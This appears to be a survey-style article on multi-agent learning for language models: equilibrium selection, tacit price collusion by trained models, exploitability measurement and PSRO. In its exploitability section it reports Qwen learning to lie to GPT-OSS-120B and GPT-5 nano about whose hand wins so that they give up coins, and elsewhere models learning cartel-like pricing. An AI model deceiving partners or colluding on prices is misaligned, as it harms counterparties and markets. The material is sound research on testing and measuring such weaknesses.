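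Misunderstanding the payoffs does not fully explain why models cooperate. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gave frontier models, without further training, a choice between taking a safe reward for themselves and paying a fee to uncover a danger to their partner. The models almost always correctly identified which option gave them the higher payoff. Yet when helping would lower its own payoff, Anthropic's Fable 5 still helped 97.9 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 46.3 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stopped helping at almost exactly the point where helping no longer gave it the higher payoff. Even without training, this generosity can be fragile. In a fuller version of the game, where the partner was also a live model, Fable 5 helped in only 5.6 percent of cases once the fee reached 0.15, less than half the safe reward.

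Both descriptions are accurate. Each update follows the reward, but the training fails because it treats each player as if the other were fixed. That is hard to excuse in self-play, where one developer controls both players and could have had three times the points.

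## Which equilibrium does training reach?

Training can also end badly in games where nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. In the classic example, the stag hunt, two hunters choose at the same time between stag and hare. If both choose stag, they catch it and each get 4. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, and a hare is always worth 3.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
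| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag earns $4q$ on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is better only when $q$ is above three quarters. Suppose two copies of a model start by hunting stag 60 percent of the time. Stag then earns 2.4, so training makes each copy less likely to hunt it. This lowers the value of stag further, and the pair ends up hunting hare. If the copies start at 80 percent, stag earns 3.2, so training makes stag more likely and the pair ends up hunting stag.

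The starting policies that lead to a given equilibrium form its basin of attraction. Two hunters can also start with different probabilities of hunting stag, $p$ and $q$. If each changes its own probability in proportion to what it gains by doing so ($4q-3$ for the first and $4p-3$ for the second), the boundary between the basins lies where $p$ and $q$ average three quarters. Hunters starting at 90 and 65 percent end at stag, while hunters starting at 90 and 55 percent end at hare. Only an eighth of all possible starting pairs lead to stag. Close to the boundary, chance in a few early games can determine which equilibrium the pair reaches, so two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end at different equilibria.

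### The safer equilibrium

The stag equilibrium is payoff dominant, meaning both players earn more there. The hare equilibrium is risk dominant, meaning it is the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the partner will do. Against a partner who picks either option with equal probability, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3. A player who leaves the stag equilibrium while the partner stays loses 1, compared with 3 for leaving the hare equilibrium.

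Learners that keep experimenting tend to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán calculates this for a slightly milder stag hunt, in which a lone stag hunter gets 1. One player at a time reconsiders its choice and usually picks whatever earns more against its partner's current action. With moderate noise in these choices, both players hunt hare 85 percent of the time and both hunt stag 12 percent of the time. As the noise approaches zero, the share of time both hunt hare approaches 100 percent. More data or a larger network would not change this, because the players already respond sensibly to each other's mistakes.

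A different learning rule can reverse the result. In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), players' earnings affect how likely they are to start exploring. This rule favours equilibria in which the worst-off player earns the most, and it keeps players at stag most of the time.

The starting point can also matter very little. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studies a simple learning program, not a language model, that sends messages to a receiver. Such games always have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver has no reason to listen. Even when the program started there, it escaped and ended between 0.980 and 0.995 on a scale where 1 is full revelation, compared with 0.985 to 0.997 when it started by revealing everything.

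### Why a model's starting habits matter

The repeated prisoner's dilemma contains a stag hunt of its own. Suppose players could choose only between tit-for-tat and constant defection in the ten-round game that Piche and colleagues used. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, and two defectors earn 10. When the strategies meet, tit-for-tat earns 9 and the defector 14. If the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability $q$, tit-for-tat is the better choice when

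$$30q + 9(1-q) > 14q + 10(1-q),$$

which holds whenever $q$ is above 1/17, or about 6 percent. With only these two strategies, cooperation would have by far the larger basin. The models that Piche and colleagues trained defected anyway, probably because they started out retaliating much less reliably than tit-for-tat does. Starting habits may also have tilted self-play in bargaining towards the seller.

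### Who enforces a high price?

Training partners can matter as much as starting habits. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to set prices in a simulated two-firm market. If the firms compete only once, the Nash equilibrium is a modest markup over cost. If they compete repeatedly, they can also sustain the much higher monopoly price, provided each would punish the other for undercutting. High prices alone don't show that the firms are deterring each other in this way, because two firms that ignore each other might both charge too much out of habit.

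Tran and Yu therefore tested how each firm would respond if the other cheated. They cloned a running market, including the agents' histories and all future random draws. In the clone, they forced one agent to cut its price by 10 percent for one period, then compared its rival's behaviour in the clone and the original. For example, both firms might charge 1.81 until one is forced down to 1.63 in the clone. A rival that matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next period of the clone but still 1.81 in the original.

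A firm that only maximises its current profit would still follow between 29 and 44 percent of a price cut, so Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the cut is unprofitable. The test correctly identified models that had been told to punish cheating, as well as table-based Q-learners, which punish in this pricing game.

In their main experiments, Tran and Yu used GRPO to train Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, against one of three partners. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. In the table, a profit of 0 is the one-period Nash level and 1 is the cartel level. The table's figures come from the first training run of each kind.

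| Training partner | Profit with its own copy | Share of a 10% cut that the copy follows |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.10 | 0% |
| A tit-for-tat rival | 0.96 | 0% |
| A rival that cheats | 0.96 | 100% |

In Tran and Yu's experiment, self-play taught the model to add half a unit to its cost, whatever its rival did. Before training, the model charged so much that it earned only 13 percent of the Nash profit. Within 50 updates, its price was close to the Nash level and looked competitive, but only because the Nash markup happens to be 0.47. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, the model still added half a unit, far below the new equilibrium markup. Its training partner had never systematically undercut it, so self-play had not taught it to respond to undercutting.

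The same kind of habit can look like collusion. In a second game, the agents traded an asset whose value they knew. A cartel in this game would trade cautiously to avoid moving the price. Models trained by self-play learned to set their order size equal to the number the prompt gave as the asset's value. In one version of the market, this earned them 1.15 times the Nash profit, close to the 1.125 times that a cartel would earn. But the collusion was accidental, since neither model reacted when the other traded more aggressively, and each traded the same way when alone.

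The tit-for-tat rival copied the model's last price, so the model's profits soon fell when it undercut the rival. In all three runs, the model learned to keep its price high. Against a copy of itself, it charged twice its cost, a round number just above the monopoly price. But it had learned only to avoid punishment, not to punish others. A firm that cut its price by 10 percent made more profit because the other did not respond.

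The cheating rival undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods. Only a costly price war, with prices well below the Nash level, would make it stop for a while. The model never learned to wage one. It learned tit-for-tat instead, matching each cut. Two copies of this model also charged twice their cost, but now a 10 percent price cut lost money. Prices and profits alone could not distinguish this pair from the pair that never punished price cuts.

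### How strong was the enforcement?

Enforcement appeared in only four of the nine runs against the cheating rival, and narrowly in two of those. In three others, the copies kept prices high, but a 10 percent cut was still profitable because the firms took turns making it. In the remaining two, the copies undercut each other into a price war. With so few runs, the true share of runs with enforcement could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent.

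Even the successful pairs were not at an equilibrium, because their price was slightly above the monopoly level. A firm could gain by cutting its price by up to 5 percent, even when the other firm matched the cut, though a 20 percent cut lost money. The model learned to match cuts as a by-product of training against a cheater, and that training did not reward it for keeping a cartel together.

The missing price war suggests that where training ends also depends on what the model happens to try. Early in a game, a war would have earned about one period's Nash profit more than matching the cuts, but in each run the model tried one in only 5 to 23 of roughly 40,000 responses to cheating. Matching is easy for a language model because it only has to copy the rival's last price from the prompt, while starting a war requires a number that isn't there. Q-learners, which try every price, found the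 war in 49 of 50 runs when they had 30 times as much experience as the language model, but in only one of 50 when they had the same amount.

Tran and Yu then replaced one response in ten with a price war and updated the model as if it had chosen the war itself. The model learned the price war in all four runs, but in three of them it used it only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it, and not at the price where its copies settled. A model that can carry out a punishment may therefore still not use it where it is needed to sustain a cartel.

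Prompting alone rarely led models to enforce high prices, regardless of what they wrote. Open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46 percent of its responses and matched price cuts in full, yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

These results come from small models, a few scripted rivals and two simplified markets. Larger models might try more strategies, although untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters tried the price war no more often. The distinction matters in practice because breaking up an enforced cartel is a different task from correcting agents that misread their market.

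### Making the equilibrium unique

If a game has several equilibria, a trainer can try to change the objective so that only one is left. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, do this for teams of language models by rewarding some randomness. Each agent $i$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r^i_t + \alpha\, H(\pi^i(\cdot \mid h^i_t))\big)\Big]$$

where $h^i_t$ is everything the agent has seen so far and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth, and it can differ between agents and situations. An agent with action values $Q^i$ then responds with the policy

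$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \frac{\exp(Q^i(h,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(Q^i(h,b)/\alpha)}.$$

Xie and colleagues call it a heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium when every agent responds to the others' policies by giving better actions a higher probability and every action a nonzero probability.

Xie and colleagues' main theorem is that only one such equilibrium exists if the lowest temperature is greater than a number $L_c$, which measures how strongly the agents' incentives depend on one another's policies. The framework assumes finitely many states, actions and observations, bounded rewards, and agents that forget nothing. They also prove that small updates approach the equilibrium at a steady rate. This result also requires that the agents' incentives change smoothly as their policies change and, in practice, that the policies keep probabilities away from zero.

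They describe a game with $L_c = 0$ as fully cooperative, but their own example shows that a fully cooperative game can have a nonzero $L_c$. Two players each choose L or R. They earn 1 each if both choose L, 0.7 each if both choose R and nothing if they differ. Their interests are identical, yet without the entropy bonus the game has three equilibria, one of them mixed. The game has a single equilibrium only when the temperature is above about 0.26. Just above that, the players nearly always choose L, the better option, but much higher temperatures reduce their payoff. At 0.5, each player chooses L only 77 percent of the time, and their average payoff falls to 0.63, less than the 0.7 they would get by always choosing R.

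In this example L is both the better and the safer choice, so the example can't show which quality the method favours. In the stag hunt, hunting stag together is better but hunting hare is safer. The same formula also gives a single equilibrium there once the temperature passes about 0.28, and in that equilibrium both players almost always hunt hare. Having a unique equilibrium therefore makes training more predictable but does not by itself improve the result.

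Xie and colleagues tested the theory on a text version of Hanabi. They froze two copies of Qwen3-4B and trained only a small network for each to choose high-level actions and text-generation settings. After about 20 updates, the estimated temperature margin over $L_c$ became positive, and the gap to the best result then shrank steadily. Without the entropy bonus, learning kept switching between conventions. These results support the theorem, but only for a small network on top of a frozen model.

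On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the version of DICE that fine-tunes the language models scored 8.5 points higher on average than other fine-tuning methods. A version that only adjusts the settings of frozen models gained 4.3 points over comparable methods. Estimating $L_c$ for a whole language model takes too much computation, so nobody knows whether the condition for a unique equilibrium held in these tests. The researchers instead monitored how far the models drifted during training, which can reveal instability but can't confirm that the equilibrium is unique. The gains may come from other parts of the method, such as its estimates of each agent's contribution.

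### Widening the better basin

Another approach leaves the equilibria unchanged and tries to get more training runs into the basin of attraction of the desired one. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) studies learners that account for how their own behaviour changes what their partner learns next.

The stag hunt shows why opponent-aware learning can help. Suppose both hunters hunt stag 70 percent of the time. Stag earns 2.8 on average and hare earns 3, so the learner's expected payoff has a slope of −0.2 in its probability of stag, and an ordinary learner moves towards hare. An opponent-aware learner also considers how its own change affects its partner's next update. If the partner's step size is 0.1, raising the learner's probability of stag raises the partner's by $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$ times as much. The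 learner's expected payoff rises by $4 \times 0.7 = 2.8$ per unit of the partner's probability, so this effect adds $0.4 \times 2.8 = 1.12$ to the slope. The total slope is +0.92, and the learner moves towards stag.

Shcherbinin and colleagues trained simple learners on a stag hunt from 441 evenly spaced starting points. Ordinary training reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0 percent of them, and opponent-aware training from 42.6 percent. Opponent-aware training succeeded from every point where ordinary training did, and most of the additional points were near the edge of that region. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it raised the share of cooperative runs from 8 to 37 percent. Learners that anticipated only their own future updates did no better than ordinary ones in either game, so the gain came from anticipating the partner.

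The theory guarantees a wider basin only if the correction points towards the desired equilibrium, and whether it does depends on the game and the starting point. The correction also shifts the point where learning converges, so in theory it should be faded out once the learners are inside the basin. In practice, fading it out made no detectable difference in the stag hunt.

The method helped neural networks much less. In a cooperative cooking game, the median score was zero with every training method, and the highest average was due to one exceptional run. In a neural version of the prisoner's dilemma, the learners converged to defection. None of these experiments used a language model.

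### When separately developed agents meet

So far, the partners have mostly been copies of each other or have trained together. Agents from different developers may have settled on different workable conventions, as Hu and colleagues' Hanabi players did. There is little direct evidence about separately fine-tuned language models, but untrained models already show the problem.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which uses no points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal from Bob. Removing the wall guarantees a net gain of 5 points. If the two interpret the light the same way with probability $a$, signalling earns $20a -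 10$ points on average, so it is better only if $a$ is above three quarters, the same threshold as in the stag hunt.

With no agreed code, the sensible choice is to remove the wall, but pairs of leading models often signalled instead and averaged well below 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a light turned on usually means cat, although it had noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning. GPT-5.2 thought it natural for the same signal to mean dog. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did choose the safe option. Greater ability didn't reliably help, since the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

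The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent, and always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. The models acted as if they shared a natural code with their copies, but they had none.

Once given a written rule against arbitrary conventions, every model removed the wall in this game. The same rule made agents too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played. Hayler and colleagues suggest building such principles into reinforcement learning, but they tested the principles only through prompts and a program that revised the agents' strategies.

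Shared associations help in some cases. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models to choose the same answer as a partner without communicating. The questions came from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where cultural knowledge mattered more. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups. More reasoning didn't help, and sometimes led to elaborate arguments for picking the first option.

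*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of one model did better than the Nash baseline in most types of two-player game, but most models fell below it in team games with three possible actions. In the negotiations in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), mixed pairs of models consistently did better than pairs of copies when their goals conflicted, though the advantage shrank as their goals became more compatible.

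In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute part of agents' failure with new partners to free-riding. When effort reduces an agent's reward, independent training often settles on an equilibrium in which one agent does most of the work. The other then fails with any new partner that doesn't do the work for it. Their method trains each agent to expect a somewhat worse partner than the one it has. An idle agent would lose the most if its partner stopped working, so it learns to contribute. They prove that in two-player games, enough of this caution rules out equilibria with more than a given amount of free-riding. In preliminary experiments with small teams, language models fine-tuned with this method also did better with unfamiliar partners.

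Such caution makes cooperation harder when it depends on trust. Under the formula with a caution setting of 1, a stag hunter would join in only if it expected its partner to hunt stag at least about 97 percent of the time, instead of 75 percent.

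## How can the exploitability of a language agent be measured?

Exploitability measures how much an opponent could gain by deliberately looking for an agent's weaknesses. Researchers can compute it exactly in small games, but for language agents they have to rely on substitute measures, each of which can miss a weakness.

If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40 percent of rounds and loses 30 percent. When a win earns 1 point and a loss loses 1, that opponent gains an average of 0.1 points per round. Always playing rock would gain nothing, and always playing scissors would lose 0.1. Mixing the three can't do better than the best of them, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who chooses all three with equal odds has an exploitability of zero.

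Many games favour one seat, so Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average over both. In a two-player zero-sum game,

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\max_{\pi'} J^1(\pi', \pi^2) + \max_{\pi'} J^2(\pi^1, \pi')\Big].$$

When an agent can play either seat in a two-player game, its exploitability is the average amount that a best-responding opponent earns against it over the two seats. In Kuhn poker at equilibrium, the second player wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand from the first. A best-responding opponent therefore averages zero over both seats against an equilibrium agent, whose exploitability is 0. Against an agent that always folds, a best-responding opponent wins one chip per hand in either seat, so that agent's exploitability is 1.

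### Exact answers in small games

Once the agent's policy is fixed, its opponent faces a single-player problem. A computer can solve it by working through the opponent's decision points from last to first. At each one, it uses the agent's bets to calculate how likely the agent is to hold each card, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose the agent moves first in Kuhn poker and bets while the opponent holds the queen. The agent must have the jack or the king. The opponent loses one chip by folding, while calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) sets out equilibrium strategies in which the first player bets with the jack a third as often as with the king. A quarter of these bets are then bluffs, so calling averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1 chip, the same as folding. If the agent instead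 bets equally often with both cards, calling breaks even on average, which is one chip better than folding.

In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) counts six decision points for one player in Kuhn poker, about 50 in a version of Leduc Hold'em, and 5,531 in an enlarged 40-card version. These numbers are small for a computer, and Timbers and colleagues could compute an exact best response in Leduc in 30 microseconds.

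Calculating exploitability requires the agent's probability of each action. A language model that reasons before answering doesn't output these probabilities directly, so a researcher has to ask for the same decision many times and count the answers. Chance variation in the counts can then look like a weakness in the agent. For example, if a player choosing uniformly at random plays rock 38 times in 100, paper 32 times and scissors 30 times, always playing paper against it seems to gain 0.08 per round.

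In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) guarded against this by using half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's action and the other half to measure that action's payoff. Foster prompted six current models, without training them, to play matching pennies with unequal prizes. In one version, a player could earn eight times the base prize by winning with a particular action. At equilibrium, that player still chooses each action half the time, because its choices have to keep the opponent indifferent between its own actions. When the models reasoned first, they chose the action with the large prize at least 95 percent of the time.

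Giving the models a random-number tool made them less exploitable, but an opponent could still earn about 4 to 14 percent more than its equilibrium payoff against four of them. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These gains also depend on what the opponent knows. In the version with equal prizes, Gemma 4 reasoned and then, in all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player, chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster varied the order, so Gemma 4 chose each action half the time overall. An opponent who knew the order could win every round, while one who saw only the totals would find nothing to exploit.

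Calculating exploitability exactly is infeasible when an action can be any sentence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{164}$ possible messages of 35 tokens. Timbers and colleagues describe the calculation as barely feasible for limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit game, which has about $10^{160}$. For a language agent, the calculation would also require the agent's replies to every possible message.

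### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

Researchers can freeze the agent and train an opponent against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. A true best response would earn at least as much as the trained opponent, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability.

Timbers and colleagues checked how close this bound comes to the true exploitability in games small enough to solve. Their attacker, which combined search with a neural network, found 93 percent of the exploitability of an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in Leduc, and 97 percent in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. Against the same Leduc agent, a near-equilibrium program won only 30 percent of what a best response would have won, so that match revealed much less of the agent's exploitability.

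In larger games, the result depended on the search method. The researchers tested their attacker in a simplified version of no-limit hold'em against players with known weaknesses. It found 69 percent of the possible gain against a player who always calls, while an older search method designed for poker found 99 percent. Against a player who acts at random, the new attacker found 99 percent and the older method found 65 percent.

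A failed attack can also mean that the attacker never began to learn. In chess, the attacker learned to beat an early version of a program but not later ones. Timbers and colleagues think it got no useful feedback against the later versions because it never won. In Go, the attacker learned to beat the program however long the program searched, though learning took longer when the program searched longer. But these wins relied on automatic scoring, which counted stones that human players would have agreed to remove as dead, and the program would have won under human scoring.

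They also point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. The amount of training an attacker needs to find a win is a more informative measure of such programs than the final score.

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) used trained opponents to track an agent's progress. The agent, Solly, is a small neural network that learned Liar's Poker by self-play, not a language model. In the three-player version, each player holds three digits between 1 and 3, and the players bid on how often a digit appears across all the hands. A bid of "four 2s" is a claim that the hands contain at least four 2s in total. When everyone else challenges the final bid, the bidder wins a point from each of them if the bid was right and loses a point to each of them if it was wrong.

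The researchers froze Solly at various points in its training and trained an opponent against two copies of each frozen version for a million steps. The opponent earned about 1.0 point per round against a version with only 10,000 steps of training, but about 0.25 against much later versions, so Solly had evidently become harder to exploit. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 points per round. An opponent with hidden layers four times as large did no better, so network size was probably not the limit, but a different learning method might still exploit Solly more.

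Playing against people revealed less of Solly's exploitability than playing against the trained opponent. In the two-player version, Wall Street veterans of the game won 4 points per 100 hands against Solly (standard error 10), while the trained opponent won 12 (standard error 3).

### Exploiting GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to maximise its own reward in Trust-and-Split against a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which they froze and set to low reasoning effort. Qwen did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS, and the gap between their rewards widened. They averaged the result over three runs, each taking about 56 hours on one GPU.

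Each coin is worth more to the player with the winning hand, and Qwen sometimes misstated whose hand that was. For example, when Qwen had scissors and GPT-OSS had rock, Qwen would say that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS should claim fewer. GPT-OSS accepted this, and in one published exchange it used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider that Qwen might be deceiving it.

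The same training also worked against GPT-5 nano, again at low reasoning effort. The attacker began to exploit it after about 150 steps, and its lead was still growing when training ended. The run cost about $300 in OpenAI fees, and cost and rate limits kept the experiment to one random seed. One run shows that a weakness exists, but not how reliably an attacker would find it. Both victims might have caught the false claim if they had reasoned longer.

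These attacks took few resources, but they show little about how much more an attacker could gain with greater resources. Piche and colleagues tracked the attacker's gain during training but used only one size of attacker. An attacker trained in the same way could not exploit agents trained with Advantage Alignment.

Some bargaining experiments measured exploitability without using the term. For example, Liu and colleagues trained a buyer against a frozen seller, and the buyer's profit is a lower bound on the seller's exploitability.

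### Taking the worst result against a fixed population

It is cheaper to play the agent against a fixed set of opponents $P$ and take the worst result. If $J(\sigma, \pi)$ is what opponent $\sigma$ earns against the agent's policy $\pi$, the measure is

$$\max_{\sigma \in P} J(\sigma, \pi).$$

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured the exploitability of 43 programs from two competitions held in the early 2000s. Some of the programs always play the same move or follow a fixed sequence, while others try to predict their opponent. In matches of 1,000 rounds, the programs lost an average of 316.1 points to their worst opponent in the population. The researchers then trained eight attackers against each program, and the average loss to the most successful attacker was 420.3 points. The average loss to the worst opponent in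 the population was therefore 75.2 percent of the average loss to the best trained attacker. For most programs, the figure was between 50 and 100 percent.

A population of opponents can miss a weakness if none of its members targets it. Suppose the player who favours rock faced only two opponents, one that always plays rock and one that always plays scissors. The player's worst result would be zero, because neither opponent plays paper.

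The measure can also overestimate exploitability. A player that chooses at random can't lose on average, but in Lanctot and colleagues' tests it appeared to lose 9.31 points per match to the opponent that did best against it, partly because the highest of many noisy averages tends to be above zero.

An agent built on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, gained an average of 201 points per match and lost 45.8 to the opponent that did best against it. The best program gained 288 and lost less than 4. Both numbers are useful because an agent must depart from random play to beat weak opponents, which can make it predictable.

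Other tests of language models rely on a few ready-made opponents. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) evaluates agents trained by self-play, including negotiators, against fixed GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 models. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), some large models matched or beat poker programs that were not near equilibrium, even though the models' own play was far from equilibrium. Liu and colleagues' hostile sellers never learned from the buyer's habits. An agent can do well in all these tests and still have a weakness that an opponent would find with practice.

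Opponents that adapt during a match are a harder test. Murgoci and colleagues built a poker agent that uses the record of earlier hands to infer how its opponent plays. In Leduc poker, it won 1.16 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand against weak players it had never met, but only 0.52 when the researchers hid the record. An opponent like this could look for weaknesses in many agents without new training for each one.

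Fixed opponents also become less informative once developers use them to improve an agent. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) warn that programs tuned against fixed opponents may merely fit those opponents' flaws.

### Reducing speech to a few moves

Another option is to sort statements into clusters that each count as one move, as Xu and colleagues did for Werewolf. If the simplified game is small enough, a computer can calculate exploitability in it exactly. But this doesn't test sentences outside the clusters.

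If a researcher simplified Trust-and-Split so that players could only send messages claiming to hold rock, paper or scissors, they could still lie about their hands but could not say that scissors beat rock. An exact solution of this simplified game would therefore miss the trick that Qwen learned.

Sentences in the same cluster can also affect the agent differently. A calm claim to be the Seer and a panicked one count as the same move, even if the villagers would believe only the calm one. The solver uses their average effect, but a real attacker could choose the more convincing one. The solver might also find an attack that depends on replies the agent would never give, so researchers still have to test the attack on the agent itself.

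Even in poker, the result depends on which moves the search is allowed to consider. Timbers and colleagues report that the older poker search sometimes did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet the size of the pot or all its chips. A perfect search would do at least as well with the larger set, which includes every move in the smaller one, but an imperfect search can do worse.

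### Games with shared interests or more players

In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent loses whatever its opponent gains, but in mixed-motive games the two amounts can differ greatly. Suppose both players in Trust-and-Split claim all ten coins and get five each. The player with the losing hand earns 5 points and the other earns 50. If the player with the losing hand persuades the other to claim nothing, it gains 5 more points and the other loses 50. The exploitability of the persuaded agent could be 5 or 50, depending on whether it is measured by the attacker's gain or the victim's loss.

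The choice also affects how to train the attacker. In bargaining, an attacker trained only to harm the agent can simply refuse every deal. Any buyer that never overpays then ends up with zero, so this worst case doesn't distinguish good negotiators from bad ones. An attacker that maximises its own reward is more realistic, but it may miss a strategy that greatly harms the agent and earns the attacker nothing.

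*ApproxED* (2023) uses another common definition: how much players can gain by changing their own strategies while the others keep theirs. This measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium, but it can favour bad outcomes. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues used, two players who always defect score zero, since neither can gain by changing alone. Two tit-for-tat players earn three times as much as the defectors but score above zero, because either could earn 32 points instead of 30 by defecting in the last round.

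Piche and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case guarantee is hard to define in such games. They tested their agents against greedy and learning opponents instead.

In games with more than two players, the researcher must also decide how many of the other players attack the agent. Dewey and colleagues trained one attacker against two copies of Solly. Two attackers cooperating against one copy might take more from it, and equilibrium play does not protect against this, as the alliances in Diplomacy show. Other players can also affect the result without planning to. Solly gained 9 points per 100 hands against OpenAI's o3 in the two-player game. In a three-player game with two copies of o3, Solly lost 3 points per 100 rounds, while one copy gained 15 and the other lost 12. Dewey and colleagues suspect that one copy gained information about the other's hand because both bid in the same predictable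 way.

### What a sound report would state

A claim that nobody could exploit an agent means little without a description of the attack. In a sound report, researchers would state whether they measured the attacker's gain, the agent's loss or the distance from equilibrium. They would also state how many games and how much computation the attacker was allowed, and show how its gain grew during training. If the gain was still rising at the end, as it was against GPT-5 nano, the final figure depends partly on when the researchers stopped training.

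The attacker's access matters just as much. The attacker might see only the agent's messages, or also know its prompt, action probabilities or weights. KataGo's attacker could query KataGo's network while planning its moves. When Dewey and colleagues showed language models the probabilities that Solly would give to each move in their position, most of the models did better, and some came out ahead of Solly.

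The report would also give the number of random seeds and the result of each run. An average is misleading because if one attacker in eight finds a weakness, the agent has that weakness. The most successful attacker should then play new games against the agent, so that luck in the first games doesn't inflate the result.

Finally, the report would describe the learning algorithm used in the search, the attacker's starting point, and the moves or messages available to it. Trying more than one search method is worthwhile because the two poker searches performed so differently. Researchers can also test the attack on an agent with a known weakness, as Timbers and colleagues did with players that always fold or always call. For example, they could instruct a copy of a negotiating agent to give in whenever its partner mentions a rival offer. If the attack doesn't find this weakness, its failure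 against the original agent is poor evidence that the agent is safe.

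## Can equilibrium solvers work with strategies written by a language model?

An equilibrium solver calculates how to mix strategies so that no player gains by switching, but it needs a list of strategies to work from, and nobody can list every possible sentence or program. The policy-space response oracles (PSRO) method builds the list gradually instead, and researchers have used language models to write the entries. This works fairly well in small games, and some of the resulting players lose little to outside opponents. But the proof that PSRO reaches an equilibrium assumes that it finds a better strategy whenever one exists, and a language model may never write that strategy.

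### PSRO in rock-paper-scissors

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced PSRO, a training loop, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, the policies found so far play one another, and their average results go into a table. A solver finds an equilibrium of that table. The trainer then freezes the equilibrium mixture, trains a best response to it and adds the new policy to the population. The loop ends when the best response gains nothing.

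Here is the whole process for a population that starts with rock, where a win earns 1 and a loss costs 1.

| Round | Population | Equilibrium of the table | Best response | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None is better | 0 |

In symbols, let $M_{ij}$ be the average payoff of policy $i$ against policy $j$. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the solver and the trainer compute

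$$\sigma \in \arg\max_{\sigma} \min_j \sum_i \sigma_i M_{ij}, \qquad \pi_{\text{new}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_j \sigma_j\, u(\pi, \pi_j)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the probability of policy $i$ in the mixture and $u(\pi, \pi_j)$ is the payoff of $\pi$ against $\pi_j$.

Plain self-play also goes from rock to paper to scissors, but it then trains only against scissors, so it returns to rock and repeats the cycle. PSRO keeps the old policies in the table. By round 3, rock gains nothing overall because it beats scissors but loses to paper, so the cycle stops.

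If an exact best response gains nothing, neither can any other policy in the full game, so the mixture is an equilibrium. In a finite game the loop must eventually reach an equilibrium, though it may have to add every strategy first, as it does here. Exploitability may not fall in every round. Always playing paper is just as exploitable as always playing rock, and Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, their survey of the method, that exploitability can even rise until the last round.

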